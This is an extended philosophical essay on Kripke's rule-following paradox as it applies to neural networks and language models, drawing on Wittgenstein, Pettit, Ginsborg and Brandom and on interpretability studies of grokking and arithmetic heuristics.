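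x capped-plus y = x + y, if the total is 112 or less
x capped-plus y = 112, otherwise

Addition and capped-plus agree on all 3,249 examples, so the network's training error was zero for both functions. Its answer of 112 is wrong if it was supposed to add, but correct if it was supposed to compute capped-plus.

The engineers can read every weight and calculate the network's output for any input it accepts. This is close to the complete knowledge that Kripke's sceptic could grant Jones only for the sake of argument. The engineers can use it to work out everything the network will do, but not which function it should be computing.

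A better design would have the network write its answer digit by digit, and it might then give 125. But there would still be a largest number it could take in, and the sceptic could define a function that matches addition up to that number and differs just beyond it. More training examples rule out some such functions but leave infinitely many others.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models and consider several replies. One appeals to inductive biases, features of a network's design or training that make it favour some functions over others. A bias towards simple functions might explain why a network outputs 125, but not why it ought to. Another appeals to learning in the limit, the mathematical study of learners that eventually settle on a rule as they receive more examples.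 Barman and colleagues argue that this doesn't answer Kripke either.

If the network's chip overheats and prints 5, the engineers will call this a hardware fault, because they compare the chip's output with what the stored weights lead to, which is 112. They may also compare the weights with their own aim, a network that adds, and say that the weights are wrong. The stored weights resemble Wittgenstein's drawing of a machine, because they are a list of numbers that engineers read as showing how a chip is supposed to behave.

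Barman and colleagues say that we should not expect models to have learned to follow rules from finite use, and that the problem of plus and quus predicts that their performance will collapse on longer sums. But Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about outputs. He would put the same challenge to a network that had answered every sum correctly for a hundred years. Experiments can test whether performance collapses, but a collapse would show that a network doesn't conform to addition, which is a more ordinary problem than the one the sceptic raises.

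They also propose that a learner needs abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure to its own result. Both might well help a learner go beyond its examples. Neither solves the sceptic's problem, though, because Wittgenstein's pupil had already learned to apply "+2" to his own last result and still applied it differently after 1000.

### Why people and symbols are no better off

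A program that stores an explicit rule for addition is in the same position as the network. The rule consists of symbols, and storing them doesn't settle what the plus sign means, just as we saw that a structured sentence in someone's head wouldn't settle what its symbol for "no" means.

The paradox applies to human brains too. A neuroscientist with a complete map of Jones's neurons could predict her answers, as the engineers can predict the network's. But the neuroscientist would find a finite organ that has done a finite number of sums, gets tired and sometimes makes mistakes. Raleigh points out that Wittgenstein thought even a complete causal account of the brain would not answer the question about meaning.

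*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a post on a University of Notre Dame blog, draws the same conclusion about children and language models. A child who has to continue 1, 3, 5, 7 might write 111. She could be listing the numbers that solve this equation:

(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0

The post recommends a practical standard. We give children exams and test computer chips, and after enough testing we stop worrying. The post suggests that examining how a learner reaches an answer is better than counting correct answers, but it warns that a language model's written reasoning is only more output and may not show how the model arrived at its answer. This warning is sensible for predicting what the model will do next. It doesn't put people in a better position than models to answer Kripke's sceptic, because a child's written working also fits more than one procedure.

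So nobody can use quus alone to show that people grasp addition and networks don't. Someone who says a network can't mean addition because its training also fits quus has to say the same about Jones. To separate the two cases, they need an answer to the sceptic that works for people but not for networks.

### Better dispositions

Simon Blackburn tried to answer the objection that dispositions are finite. A fragile glass on a kitchen shelf would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Jones may likewise have a disposition that covers enormous numbers. The answer it determines is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she uses for small ones.

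The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for Blackburn's account of rule-following. First, using a procedure is itself following a rule, so Blackburn can't use procedures to explain what following a rule is. Second, Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same glass near Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she therefore has the potential to become world champion.

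This second difficulty is less serious for some machines. He and Wu, for example, gave their string-reversing controller more memory and saw what it did. But the added memory has to work in the same way as the original, and the sceptic will ask what counts as the same way.

To account for mistakes, Jared Warren proposes that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give sums in normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general mental functioning, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are approaches zero as she answers more questions.

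The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones might reliably give sums when clear-headed and still mean some function like quus, which she reliably gets wrong. To exclude this, Warren would have to include in his description of normal situations that Jones means addition, which is what he set out to explain. He could reply that, on his theory, meaning addition consists in giving sums in such situations, so there is nothing to exclude. But then we can ask why Jones's sober answers set the standard for her drunken ones. It's also unclear what the theory implies about Smith, who may be clear-headed when he forgets to carry.

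If Warren's account is right, it doesn't favour people over networks in principle. If a network runs on an undamaged chip and gives sums as reliably as Jones does, it satisfies the same condition. The network with 113 output units wouldn't satisfy it for addition, because it gives 112 for large sums even when nothing interferes with it. On this view, we would naturally say it computes capped-plus correctly.

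### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists think it is a fact that Jones means addition by "plus", and that nobody can explain this fact without mentioning meaning or understanding. They think the sceptic failed to find it because the sceptic would accept only facts of other kinds, such as past answers, images and dispositions.

Kripke called this answer desperate because it leaves the basic state "completely mysterious". He also couldn't see what would stop any finite state of mind from being interpreted as a state of meaning quus. Boghossian replied that Kripke needed an argument that facts about meaning are inherently odd, but never gave one. Many philosophers accept basic facts of other kinds.

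In McDowell's version, not everything that comes into a person's mind needs an interpretation. If Jones thinks "add two", her thought already has a content, and writing 1002 after 1000 accords with it. There seems to be a gap when we look at her "sideways-on", as someone would who took no part in practices like counting by twos and perceived only noises and marks.

Ginsborg objects that this describes an adult who already understands "add two", but Wittgenstein wrote about a pupil who is still learning. When the pupil first continued the natural numbers, nobody had introduced him to the expression "+1", so he wasn't applying an understanding of it. Even if we say he had the rule without the words, children seem to come to grasp such rules by copying and continuing series. Ginsborg therefore thinks that "going on" is more basic than following a rule. A baby can learn to clap when an adult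 claps, well before it has a concept of clapping. On her view, the pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong because that number doesn't fit what he did before, and we can say this without mentioning a rule.

The boy thinks that 1004 does fit. Ginsborg cannot correct him by appealing to a deeper fact, because she takes fit to be basic. That may be a weakness, but Wittgenstein also thought that a teacher has no more reasons to give at this point.

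Non-reductionists also have to explain how understanding guides anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as three claims that seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. What Jones means by "plus" guides her when she answers.
2. A person can interpret any state of meaning in more than one way.
3. Something that a person can interpret in more than one way can't guide her.

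McDowell can reject the second claim. But Boghossian argues that even then Jones would have to infer from her rule what to do in this case, and inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so a regress begins. Alexander Miller answers that Jones applies the rule without further inference, because she was trained in a practice of following rules of that sort. This stops the regress, though Miller's "training" and "practice" already involve meaning, and he doesn't think anyone can explain them further.

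The implications of non-reductionism for networks are unclear. If meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, we won't find it by listing a network's weights or a brain's neurons. We credit people with such states because of what they say and do and how they were taught. A non-reductionist who refuses to credit a network with such states needs to say which of these grounds is missing.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

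Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything as "insane and intolerable". On behalf of Wittgenstein, he conceded that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, and asked instead when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and when her mistakes aren't bizarre. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57, she seems to have forgotten to carry, but an answer of 5 would be bizarre. Saying that someone means addition is useful because it helps people decide whom to rely on, as when a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way other people do.

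Boghossian and others object that the sceptical solution depends on the facts it gives up. On the usual reading, "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact but has some other use, as "Let's write a fugue!" expresses a plan. Such sentences can still be used correctly or incorrectly. We would say that Glenn uses "Let's write a fugue!" correctly if he plans to write a fugue, but a sceptic could say that he uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Some fact about Glenn or the people around him has to rule out the second standard, and the sceptical solution starts from the premise that there is no such fact.

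George Wilson thinks Kripke's argument defeats only the idea that speakers first pick out a property and then attach a word to it. On his reading, there may be another kind of fact about meaning, which people settle gradually as they use a word. Critics have replied that the sceptic can attack these facts too.

If the sceptical solution works, people could be entitled to say that a network means addition when its answers agree with theirs in the right way. Whether agreement is enough depends on what role the network can play in the community that corrects answers.

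### Can symmetry fix the rule?

Two recent proposals try to show mathematically how a short example could determine what a function does with longer inputs. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) begins with quus and then turns to lists. Suppose we know only that a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, turning [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], or it might leave lists of three items unchanged.

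They show that two symmetries settle the question. We get the same result whether we replace items with other items before or after applying the function. The same is true of deleting every item of a chosen kind.

1. The function swaps 2 and 3. By the first symmetry, it swaps any two different items.
2. If we delete 4 from [2, 4, 3], we get [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2]. By the second symmetry, deleting 4 from the unknown answer must also leave [3, 2]. So the answer contains 3 and 2 once each, with 3 first.
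3. If we delete 3 instead, we get [2, 4], which becomes [4, 2]. So 4 comes before 2.
4. If we delete 2, we get [4, 3], which becomes [3, 4]. So 3 comes before 4.
5. The function can't introduce new items, because deleting an item that isn't in the list changes nothing. The answer is therefore [3, 4, 2].

The same reasoning works for lists of any length, so one example with two items determines the whole function. The proof doesn't use the meaning of "reverse". But it doesn't cover addition, because these functions only rearrange, repeat or drop items already in the list. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125, which contains a 1 and a 2 that appear in neither number.

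Addition has a comparable symmetry. If we raise either number by one, the answer goes up by one. This symmetry and the fact that 0 + 0 = 0 determine every sum. Quus breaks the symmetry at 57, because 56 quus 56 is 112 while 57 quus 56 is 5. A learner that had to respect this symmetry could not compute quus. But the sceptic will ask what "goes up by one" means, and Wittgenstein's pupil could agree with that statement and still go wrong past 1000. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the sceptic could restart the regress with the symmetries themselves, and don't claim to have solved the philosophical problem.

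He and Wu build the symmetry into the learner, so it doesn't have to understand a statement of it. Their string-reversing learner that stored symbols by position read a coordinate, a quantity that keeps taking new values as the input grows. The one with a counter read only coincidences, meaning whether two things are the same. They prove that any learner that reads a coordinate while it answers could have a twin that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer one. If a learner reads only coincidences and has a limited number of states, finite experience can fix what it does with every input its memory can hold. They say Wittgenstein's pupil goes wrong because he reads the size of his numbers. A learner that couldn't read the size would have no state in which to start writing 1004.

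He and Wu take this to refute the claim that no finite disposition can distinguish addition from quus. It is a good answer to the objection from finitude, at least for the machines it covers. It doesn't address the objections about mistakes and about what a learner should do, and their own experiments illustrate why. When they trained their machine on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it learned a function, which they call a quus, that agreed with addition on those sums and departed from it on longer ones. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, the machines added two numbers of a hundred binary digits correctly in at least 99.2% of cases. He and Wu describe the second result as better because they wanted a machine that adds, but someone who had wanted the first function would consider it worse.

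## The view that following a rule requires a shared practice

He and Wu could call one of their machines better than the other because they had wanted a machine that adds. Many readers of Wittgenstein think that a person also needs other people in order to have a standard she can fail to meet. On their view, Jones can get 68 + 57 wrong because she lives among people who teach addition, use it to settle bills and correct one another's sums.

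### Signposts and customs

Wittgenstein uses the example of a signpost in §198 of the *Investigations*. Nothing about the wood makes it correct to walk towards the pointed end rather than away from it, and a walker could misread a written explanation too. Wittgenstein first answers that the walker has been trained to react to signposts in a particular way. That explains only what causes the reaction, so he adds that someone goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom.

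In §200 he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit down at a board and go through the moves of a chess game. An onlooker from our society would say that they are playing chess. But if they went through the same game with every move perfectly translated into a yell or a stamp of the foot, hardly anyone would call it chess. In both cases they lack a background of playing, teaching and objecting to illegal moves.

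Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, argues that a custom can fix the rules without circularity, even though the rules tell people how to act. His example is chess, which has its rules because people play it by those rules. They could have used the same pieces for a different game. Similarly, the way we use "not" makes certain rules the rules for that word, and those rules determine what it means.

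Child defends the common reading of Wittgenstein, on which speaking a language means following rules. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that Wittgenstein gave up this view in his later work and kept only an analogy between meaning and rules. Child cites a 1939 lecture in which Wittgenstein imagines pointing at a coat and saying that tailors now call its colour "Boo". Anyone with the usual training could then buy a coat of that colour, and Wittgenstein says that such people automatically follow certain rules. If Glüer and Wikforss are right, a network might use the word "red" meaningfully without following a rule for it. This wouldn't extend to "checkmate", because chess clearly has rules.

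### What agreement settles

Wittgenstein goes on to say in the 1939 lecture that "boo" might have ten thousand meanings, and that to know its meaning is to use it as other people do. This suits readers who explain correctness by agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that Kripke's sceptical solution also brings in a community whose members respond alike. But Kripke was describing only when people may say that someone means something. A cruder view would be that the correct answer is whatever most people give.

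Suppose a pawn has just advanced two squares and is attacking a king, and everybody at the chess club agrees it is checkmate, overlooking that an enemy pawn can capture the attacker en passant. On the cruder view they can't be wrong, but anti-reductionists such as McDowell would say they are, because the rules allow the capture whether or not anyone notices it.

Anti-reductionists still think agreement matters. Wittgenstein compared it to measuring, which requires constant results. If people's results with a ruler varied wildly from one minute to the next, there would be no such thing as measuring a table. But that doesn't make a table as long as most people say it is. Likewise, there would be no chess if players hardly ever agreed about legal moves, but once there is chess, whether a king is in checkmate depends on the rules and the position.

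This fits the way players talk about their mistakes much better than the cruder view. But it gives no explanation of rule-following that doesn't already rely on the ideas of rules or correctness. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* points out that this is awkward for explaining how a child learns a first language, since she has to go from having no concepts to having some. An anti-reductionist who describes the steps in between risks explaining concepts by something simpler, which anti-reductionists say is impossible.

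### Learning the rules of a first language

Wilfrid Sellars raised a related difficulty in 1954. It starts from the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules.

1. One rule for English might be "say 'red' when someone shows you a red thing and asks its colour".
2. To obey this rule, and not just happen to conform to it, a child must understand it.
3. So she must already have a language in which she can think about red things and about the word "red".
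4. That language has rules too, and she would have had to learn them in some earlier language.

Sellars's solution was that behaviour can occur because of a pattern even if the creature has no idea of it. A bee turns as it does because the turn belongs to a dance that led its ancestors' hives to nectar, but the bee doesn't intend to dance. With a small child, the adults have the pattern in mind. They encourage some of her utterances and discourage others until she says "red" at the right times.

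He later distinguished what ought to be the case from what somebody ought to do. For example, clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can't obey this rule, but the rule implies that someone ought to repair a clock that strikes late. Similarly, it ought to be the case that toddlers call red things "red", so adults ought to teach them. A child becomes a full member of the community when she can apply such rules to other people and to herself.

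During training, the network at the club is in much the same position as a toddler. It ought to print "checkmate" at checkmates, and the engineers ought to make sure it does. Nobody concludes that toddlers will never follow rules, so being trained by others can't disqualify a network. To tell whether a learner follows rules, we would have to look at what it does later.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, compared a speaker with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as the speaker, but a person who says that a car is red commits herself to its being coloured and to its not being green. Someone can ask how she knows. If it turns out she saw the car under a red street lamp, she loses her entitlement to the claim and should take it back. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

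A network that can only print "checkmate" is like the parrot. A language model may also print that the game is over, that Black has lost and that the position therefore isn't stalemate, so its outputs can reproduce the inferences. Brandom's followers give most weight to the separate question of whether the model commits itself to anything by printing them.

### Pettit's humanoids

Pettit offers an account of how creatures that don't follow rules could come to follow them. He borrows his method from David Lewis, who explained conventions by imagining people without any and showing how they would acquire them. Pettit imagines humanoids, who are like us but don't yet follow rules. He is interested in rules that nobody can state as a definition, such as the one for calling something a game. To follow such a rule, a creature must intentionally try to conform to it and be able to see that the attempt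 might fail.

The humanoids begin with sensitisation, which they share with other animals. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors will peck at new triangular doors of any colour. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and would say the same of a simple robot that did this. But the pigeon can't turn its attention from the doors to triangularity, so the property is represented in the pigeon but not *for* it.

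The humanoids also act together. To search for a certain kind of plant with a partner, a humanoid has to think about that kind and assume that her partner has the same one in mind. They might invent a word for an animal they hunt, such as "tigroo". At this stage, if one of them says "tigroo" and the other disagrees, they can leave the disagreement unresolved. Neither can be wrong, because what counts as a tigroo for each of them is settled only by their own disposition to say "tigroo".

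Teaching changes this. A master and an apprentice must assume they are trying to pick out the same kind of animal, so if they disagree, one of them must have missed something, perhaps because of poor light or bad eyesight. They can ask what others think, and in time they learn to recognise the usual sources of error for themselves. Now a humanoid can try to use "tigroo" correctly and know that she may fail. She needn't try consciously every time. Pettit compares her to a cowboy who lets the cattle wander ahead but steps in when one goes astray.

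Alexander Miller suggested that Pettit's earlier work on rule-following might be circular, because it presupposed what it was trying to explain. In the newer version, the humanoids don't have to state or think about the assumption that they share a target. They only have to act as they would if it were true. This plausibly explains how creatures could come to treat themselves as fallible, but it is less successful against Kripke's sceptic. Pettit identifies the source of an error as whatever best explains the disagreement, given that both parties are tracking the same property. The sceptic would ask which property that is, and we can't answer by listing errors until we know what they are errors about.

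### A sense of going on appropriately

Ginsborg thinks that going on with a series is more basic than following a rule, and her account doesn't need a community. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011) proposes that Jones means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57 and, in saying it, takes her answer to be appropriate to her earlier uses of the word. She can take it to be appropriate without having in mind a rule that makes it so.

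*Naïve normativity* describes a child who sorts red blocks from blue ones. She has some experience of the blocks, she wants to go on in the right way, and it seems right to her when she puts another red block on the red pile. She doesn't need language for this, or the ability to say what the blocks in each pile have in common. A sorting machine might make the same piles, but nothing would seem right or wrong to it.

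Ginsborg thus adds an attitude to the dispositions that Kripke rejected. The attitude helps with Sellars's problem, since a child could have it before she understood any rule. But the sceptic can ask what makes it an attitude towards appropriateness if the child has no idea of what would be inappropriate. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* distinguishes a reading on which the child has no conception of what makes her response appropriate from one on which she has a local conception, and rejects the first. If that is right, Ginsborg's account needs the child to have a little of what it was meant to explain.

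It is hard to say how to look for such an attitude in a network. A network may assign a high probability to "checkmate", but that is a prediction about a label, and a sorting machine could also display a number. A network that stopped after a wrong move and replaced it without being prompted would be closer to the child who takes a blue block off the red pile.

### Alone, or wrong together

Wittgenstein wrote in §202 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, so nobody can follow a rule "privately". Rule-following requires a difference between seeming right and being right, but his readers disagree about whether that difference depends on other people.

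Someone who learned to count at home and is then shipwrecked can still count. The harder case is a man who has been alone since infancy. Suppose he cuts a notch in a tree at every sunrise. One morning, after a fever, he finds two fresh notches and fills one with clay. He seems to be treating the extra notch as a mistake. Pettit accepts that a solitary individual might notice that his responses vary, work out what interferes with them and try to allow for it, but thinks this is unlikely. He mentions Simon Blackburn as a defender of private rule-following in this sense.

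Defenders of the community view can ask what makes filling in the notch a correction rather than a second mistake. Kripke's answer was that when we say the man follows a rule, we are applying our own community's tests to him. But the same question arises for a community, since a majority that corrects a minority may be making a second mistake. Other people give someone many more chances to discover an error, and they can explain it in language. It isn't clear that they add anything the man with the notches couldn't have to a small degree. The view is therefore easier to defend if it requires a lasting practice in which mistakes can be discovered, and treats sharing that practice as usual but not necessary.

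Whether a whole community can be wrong depends on the subject. In Pettit's example, people disagree about whether a telephone booth counts as a box. Only usage determines the answer, so the majority can't be mistaken. When people disagree about the colour of a cloth, the majority view is good evidence but can be wrong. Pettit also allows that an entire generation can fail to see a property that is there. He cites a suggestion that human sensitivity to violet has increased through evolution, which would explain why painters began to use the colour widely only in the 1860s.

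A community can easily misapply a rule it has made, but it can't go on forever being wrong about which rule that is. A chess club that overlooks the en passant capture is wrong, and a visitor with a rulebook could show its members why. But if every player in the world refused the capture for a century and reprinted the rulebooks without it, the rule would have changed. Wittgenstein similarly suggested that if everybody believed that twice two was five, they might have a different technique, one that we wouldn't call calculating.

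### Wittgensteinian connectionists

Philosophers who accept most of this still disagree about neural networks. In 1993 Stephen Mills argued that connectionism explains the features of language that Wittgenstein described. Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network's representation of coffee is a family of overlapping patterns, some from cups of coffee and others from cans or trees, with no core common to all. Mills compared this with Wittgenstein's family resemblances. He also pointed out that networks, like the child in the builders' tribe who learns "slab", learn from repeated examples without anyone stating a rule. And like people, networks can usually handle a vague or slightly odd use of a word, such as an order to stand "roughly there".

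Connectionists have since extended Smolensky's method of combining patterns by multiplication. Some of their models can complete Raven's matrices, which are grids of figures with one missing, without storing a statement of the rule. Those who share Mills's reading of Wittgenstein consider this a case of knowing how to go on.

In 1997, Itiel Dror and Marcelo Dascal asked whether Wittgenstein could help free the mind from rules. The answer depends on where the rules are supposed to be. Wittgenstein gives us good reason to doubt that a person who understands "add 2" must be consulting an instruction in her head, but no reason to doubt that there is a rule for adding 2 or that a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 has broken it. So he would not object to a network on the ground that it stores no rules. But he holds that a walker can go by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts,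 whatever the walker's neurons are like. The similarities Mills lists concern how a network learns and represents things, and a network's weights do not amount to a custom.

### Two agents with a code of their own

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, describe networks that do have something like a custom. To test whether agents that had never learned any human language could develop signals about themselves, they trained pairs of small networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its weights to earn more reward.

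Each agent has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a number called its context. It sees its own state only at the first of ten steps and never sees its partner's. At every step, it can send one of six tokens or stay silent. To earn the reward, it has to choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's:

correct action for the partner = remainder of (partner's state + own context + step number) after division by 3

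If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the step number is 1, the total is 7 and the correct action is 1. An agent that treats its partner's state as 0 gets a total of 5 and wrongly chooses 2.

The agents chose the right action for their partner's state 33.3% of the time without messages, which is chance, and 91.1% of the time with them. The reward didn't favour any particular code, and each of the ten training runs produced a different one. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different runs, communication gave no benefit on average. In 51 of the 90 combinations it reduced performance, because the receiver responded to each token according to the code it had learned with its original partner.

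In some conditions, each agent also received an echo of its own last message, in which a random token replaced the real one a quarter of the time. When the researchers made the echo differ from what an agent had sent, the agent became about 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. In a control condition, they trained agents with echoes from a different episode, and altering those echoes had practically no effect. The message that followed a false echo helped the partner in all ten runs. In another version of the task, an agent's state sometimes changed partway through, and after a false echo the agent sent the token for its new state instead of repeating its old message.

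Wu and Xiao conclude that the code meets Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, meaning an activity that gives words their use. The agents use tokens regularly and as part of a joint activity, and the partner's success or failure provides a public test of correctness. Wu and Xiao say that whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments.

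The results support the claim that a shared code can arise without anyone designing it, and the response to a false echo resembles correcting a slip of the tongue. But the agents seem to be at the second stage of Pettit's story. When two agents from different runs misunderstand each other, neither treats the other as mistaken or teaches the other its code. The echo can show an agent that the wrong token arrived, but not that the agent chose the wrong token for its state. The agents also did little better than chance at choosing actions in contexts missing from their training, because the input lines for those contexts had always been off. They had learned a code for one small task, and the researchers had decided what counted as success in it by setting the reward.

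### Standing in a practice

Fenoglio (2026) would not count even a much richer code as a set of norms. In *Asymmetric Communication*, he discusses reports of conventions arising among interacting language models, and calls these conventions stable patterns whose status as norms still depends on people taking them up at some stage.

Fenoglio's argument combines ideas from Wittgenstein and Brandom. When a person uses a language model, only the person judges whether an output is correct, and only people answer for the consequences of acting on it. An output that nobody reads has no standing, and one that someone reads and rejects has standing only as a rejected move. He thinks these conditions hold however capable the model is, and that a better model only makes them easier to forget.

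Fenoglio accepts evidence that models can partly recognise their own past outputs or describe tendencies that training gave them. He denies that this evidence bears on the question, because his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". Making a commitment, for him, means occupying a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if you lose your entitlement. A test of capability can't reveal such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system, but he denies that a system could acquire it through its own abilities.

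This is obviously right for some statuses. A spectator may judge fouls better than the referee, but passing tests of her eyesight and knowledge of the rules would not make her the referee, because the league has to appoint her. If making a commitment is similar, Fenoglio has a good argument against inferring that a model is responsible for its answer from the fact that it explained the answer well.

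Fenoglio also wants to draw a conclusion about understanding, but his comparison with the referee works against him. The spectator understands the offside rule without the referee's appointment. Fenoglio would reply that she is still a speaker whom others can hold to what she says. But a company also makes promises, faces lawsuits and pays fines, and few people would say that it understands anything its staff do not. So being accountable to others doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because the castaway who learned chess at home still understands checkmate, although nobody can challenge or sanction her any longer. If her past membership matters, it is because of something she took away from it, and that sounds like an ability.

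In the *Investigations*, a teacher says that a pupil has understood when he continues the series correctly often enough. The teacher is judging what the pupil can do, not assigning him a status as a league does when it appoints a referee. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, takes Wittgenstein's central point to be that saying someone understands is first of all saying that they can do something in the right way. The criterion is not a particular mental state or kind of material. Stokhof also notes that understanding comes in degrees and is relative to a comparison class, as when we say that a girl understands chess well for a four-year-old.

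Understanding isn't easy to achieve on this view. Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed. He says the watch doesn't understand, because it responds to the time but to nothing else that matters. He thinks understanding is closely connected to many other abilities, including caring and deciding, and that human practices have a point for us partly because of the bodies we have. Such an ability might be very hard to build into a network, but someone could look for it, for example by checking whether the network at the club ever objects to an illegal move.

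## Whether networks learn a rule or an approximation to it

Arithmetic is easier than chess for testing whether a network can follow rules, because people agree on the right answers and an experimenter can make up as many new problems as she needs. It is also the first case where the competing views lead to different predictions. If a learner can pick up only similarities from examples, a network trained on some sums should do well on similar ones and badly on the rest. If a good enough learner can extract the rule, some networks should get the rest right too, and it should be possible to find what inside them explains this.

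### One table and two ways to fill it in

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 gives 2, because counting four hours on from 3 goes past 0 and stops at 2. There are only 25 possible sums. Suppose a learner sees fifteen of them, and the experimenter keeps back the ten that have question marks:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
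| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

A lookup table that stores the fifteen sums makes no mistakes on them but has no entry for 3 + 4. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, ways to fill the ten missing entries with numbers from 0 to 4. All of them agree with the fifteen examples, but only one is modular addition.

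A general method applies the same steps to every pair of numbers, so it works equally well for pairs the learner has never seen. One such method for addition modulo 5 uses a dial that turns 72 degrees, a fifth of a circle, for each unit. To add 3 and 4, the dial turns 216 degrees and then another 288. The total is 504 degrees, which leaves the dial in the same position as a turn of 144 degrees, or 2 units.

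A network that gets all fifteen sums right could contain either of these, or a mixture. As with Evans's two speakers, we can distinguish them by their answers only on new cases, which here are the ten missing sums.

### Networks that generalised late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these pairs right but failed on most of the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

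When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found something very like the dial:

1. The first layer turns each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, which together give a position on a circle.
2. The middle layers combine the two positions with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is the position for the sum.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the position for the sum. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero.

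For 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock, this method would give the right answer, 2, a score of 1. It would give 1 and 3 a score of 0.31 each, and 0 and 4 a score of −0.81 each. With 113 hours, a single slow dial is less reliable, because the numbers next to the right answer score 0.998. The network therefore used five dials, turning 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the slow one. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the numbers next to it score about −2 each.

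Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculations. Its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five speeds, but rose slightly above its original level when they removed everything else instead. By Aizawa's standard the network has a tacit rule, because one mechanism produces the answer for every pair, including the 70% that were not in its training data. This is strong evidence against the claim that a learner can get only a summary of the examples it learns from.

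The dials also developed early, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy improved when the network lost the answers it had memorised. Weight decay, a common feature of training that steadily shrinks all the weights, caused this loss, since a compact method needs less weight than a store of answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised. With enough training data, they generalised without a delay. So whether a network learns a rule or a lookup table from the same sums can depend on training choices unrelated to arithmetic.

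Later work found that engineers' choices also affect which rule a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned quite different mechanisms for the same task.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same late generalisation and the same trigonometry when the numbers are pictures and the network is a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. This counts only modestly against the argument that no learner could get from images to a rule, because in the version whose workings the paper analyses, each number always has the same picture. The pictures therefore serve as symbols, and the network never had to learn that two different drawings can both be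 a 7.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to continue text, and their methods look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced a single unit's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the output changed. In the Llama 3 model they examined most closely, about 200 units in each later layer (1.5% of the layer's units) were enough to explain most of its correct answers.

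Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Such units could together produce 158. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 has its score raised by all three.

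Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between a general algorithm and memorisation. When they switched off the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. In saved copies of a model called Pythia from different stages of its training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Llama 3 had enough relevant heuristics even for the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support than on problems it got right.

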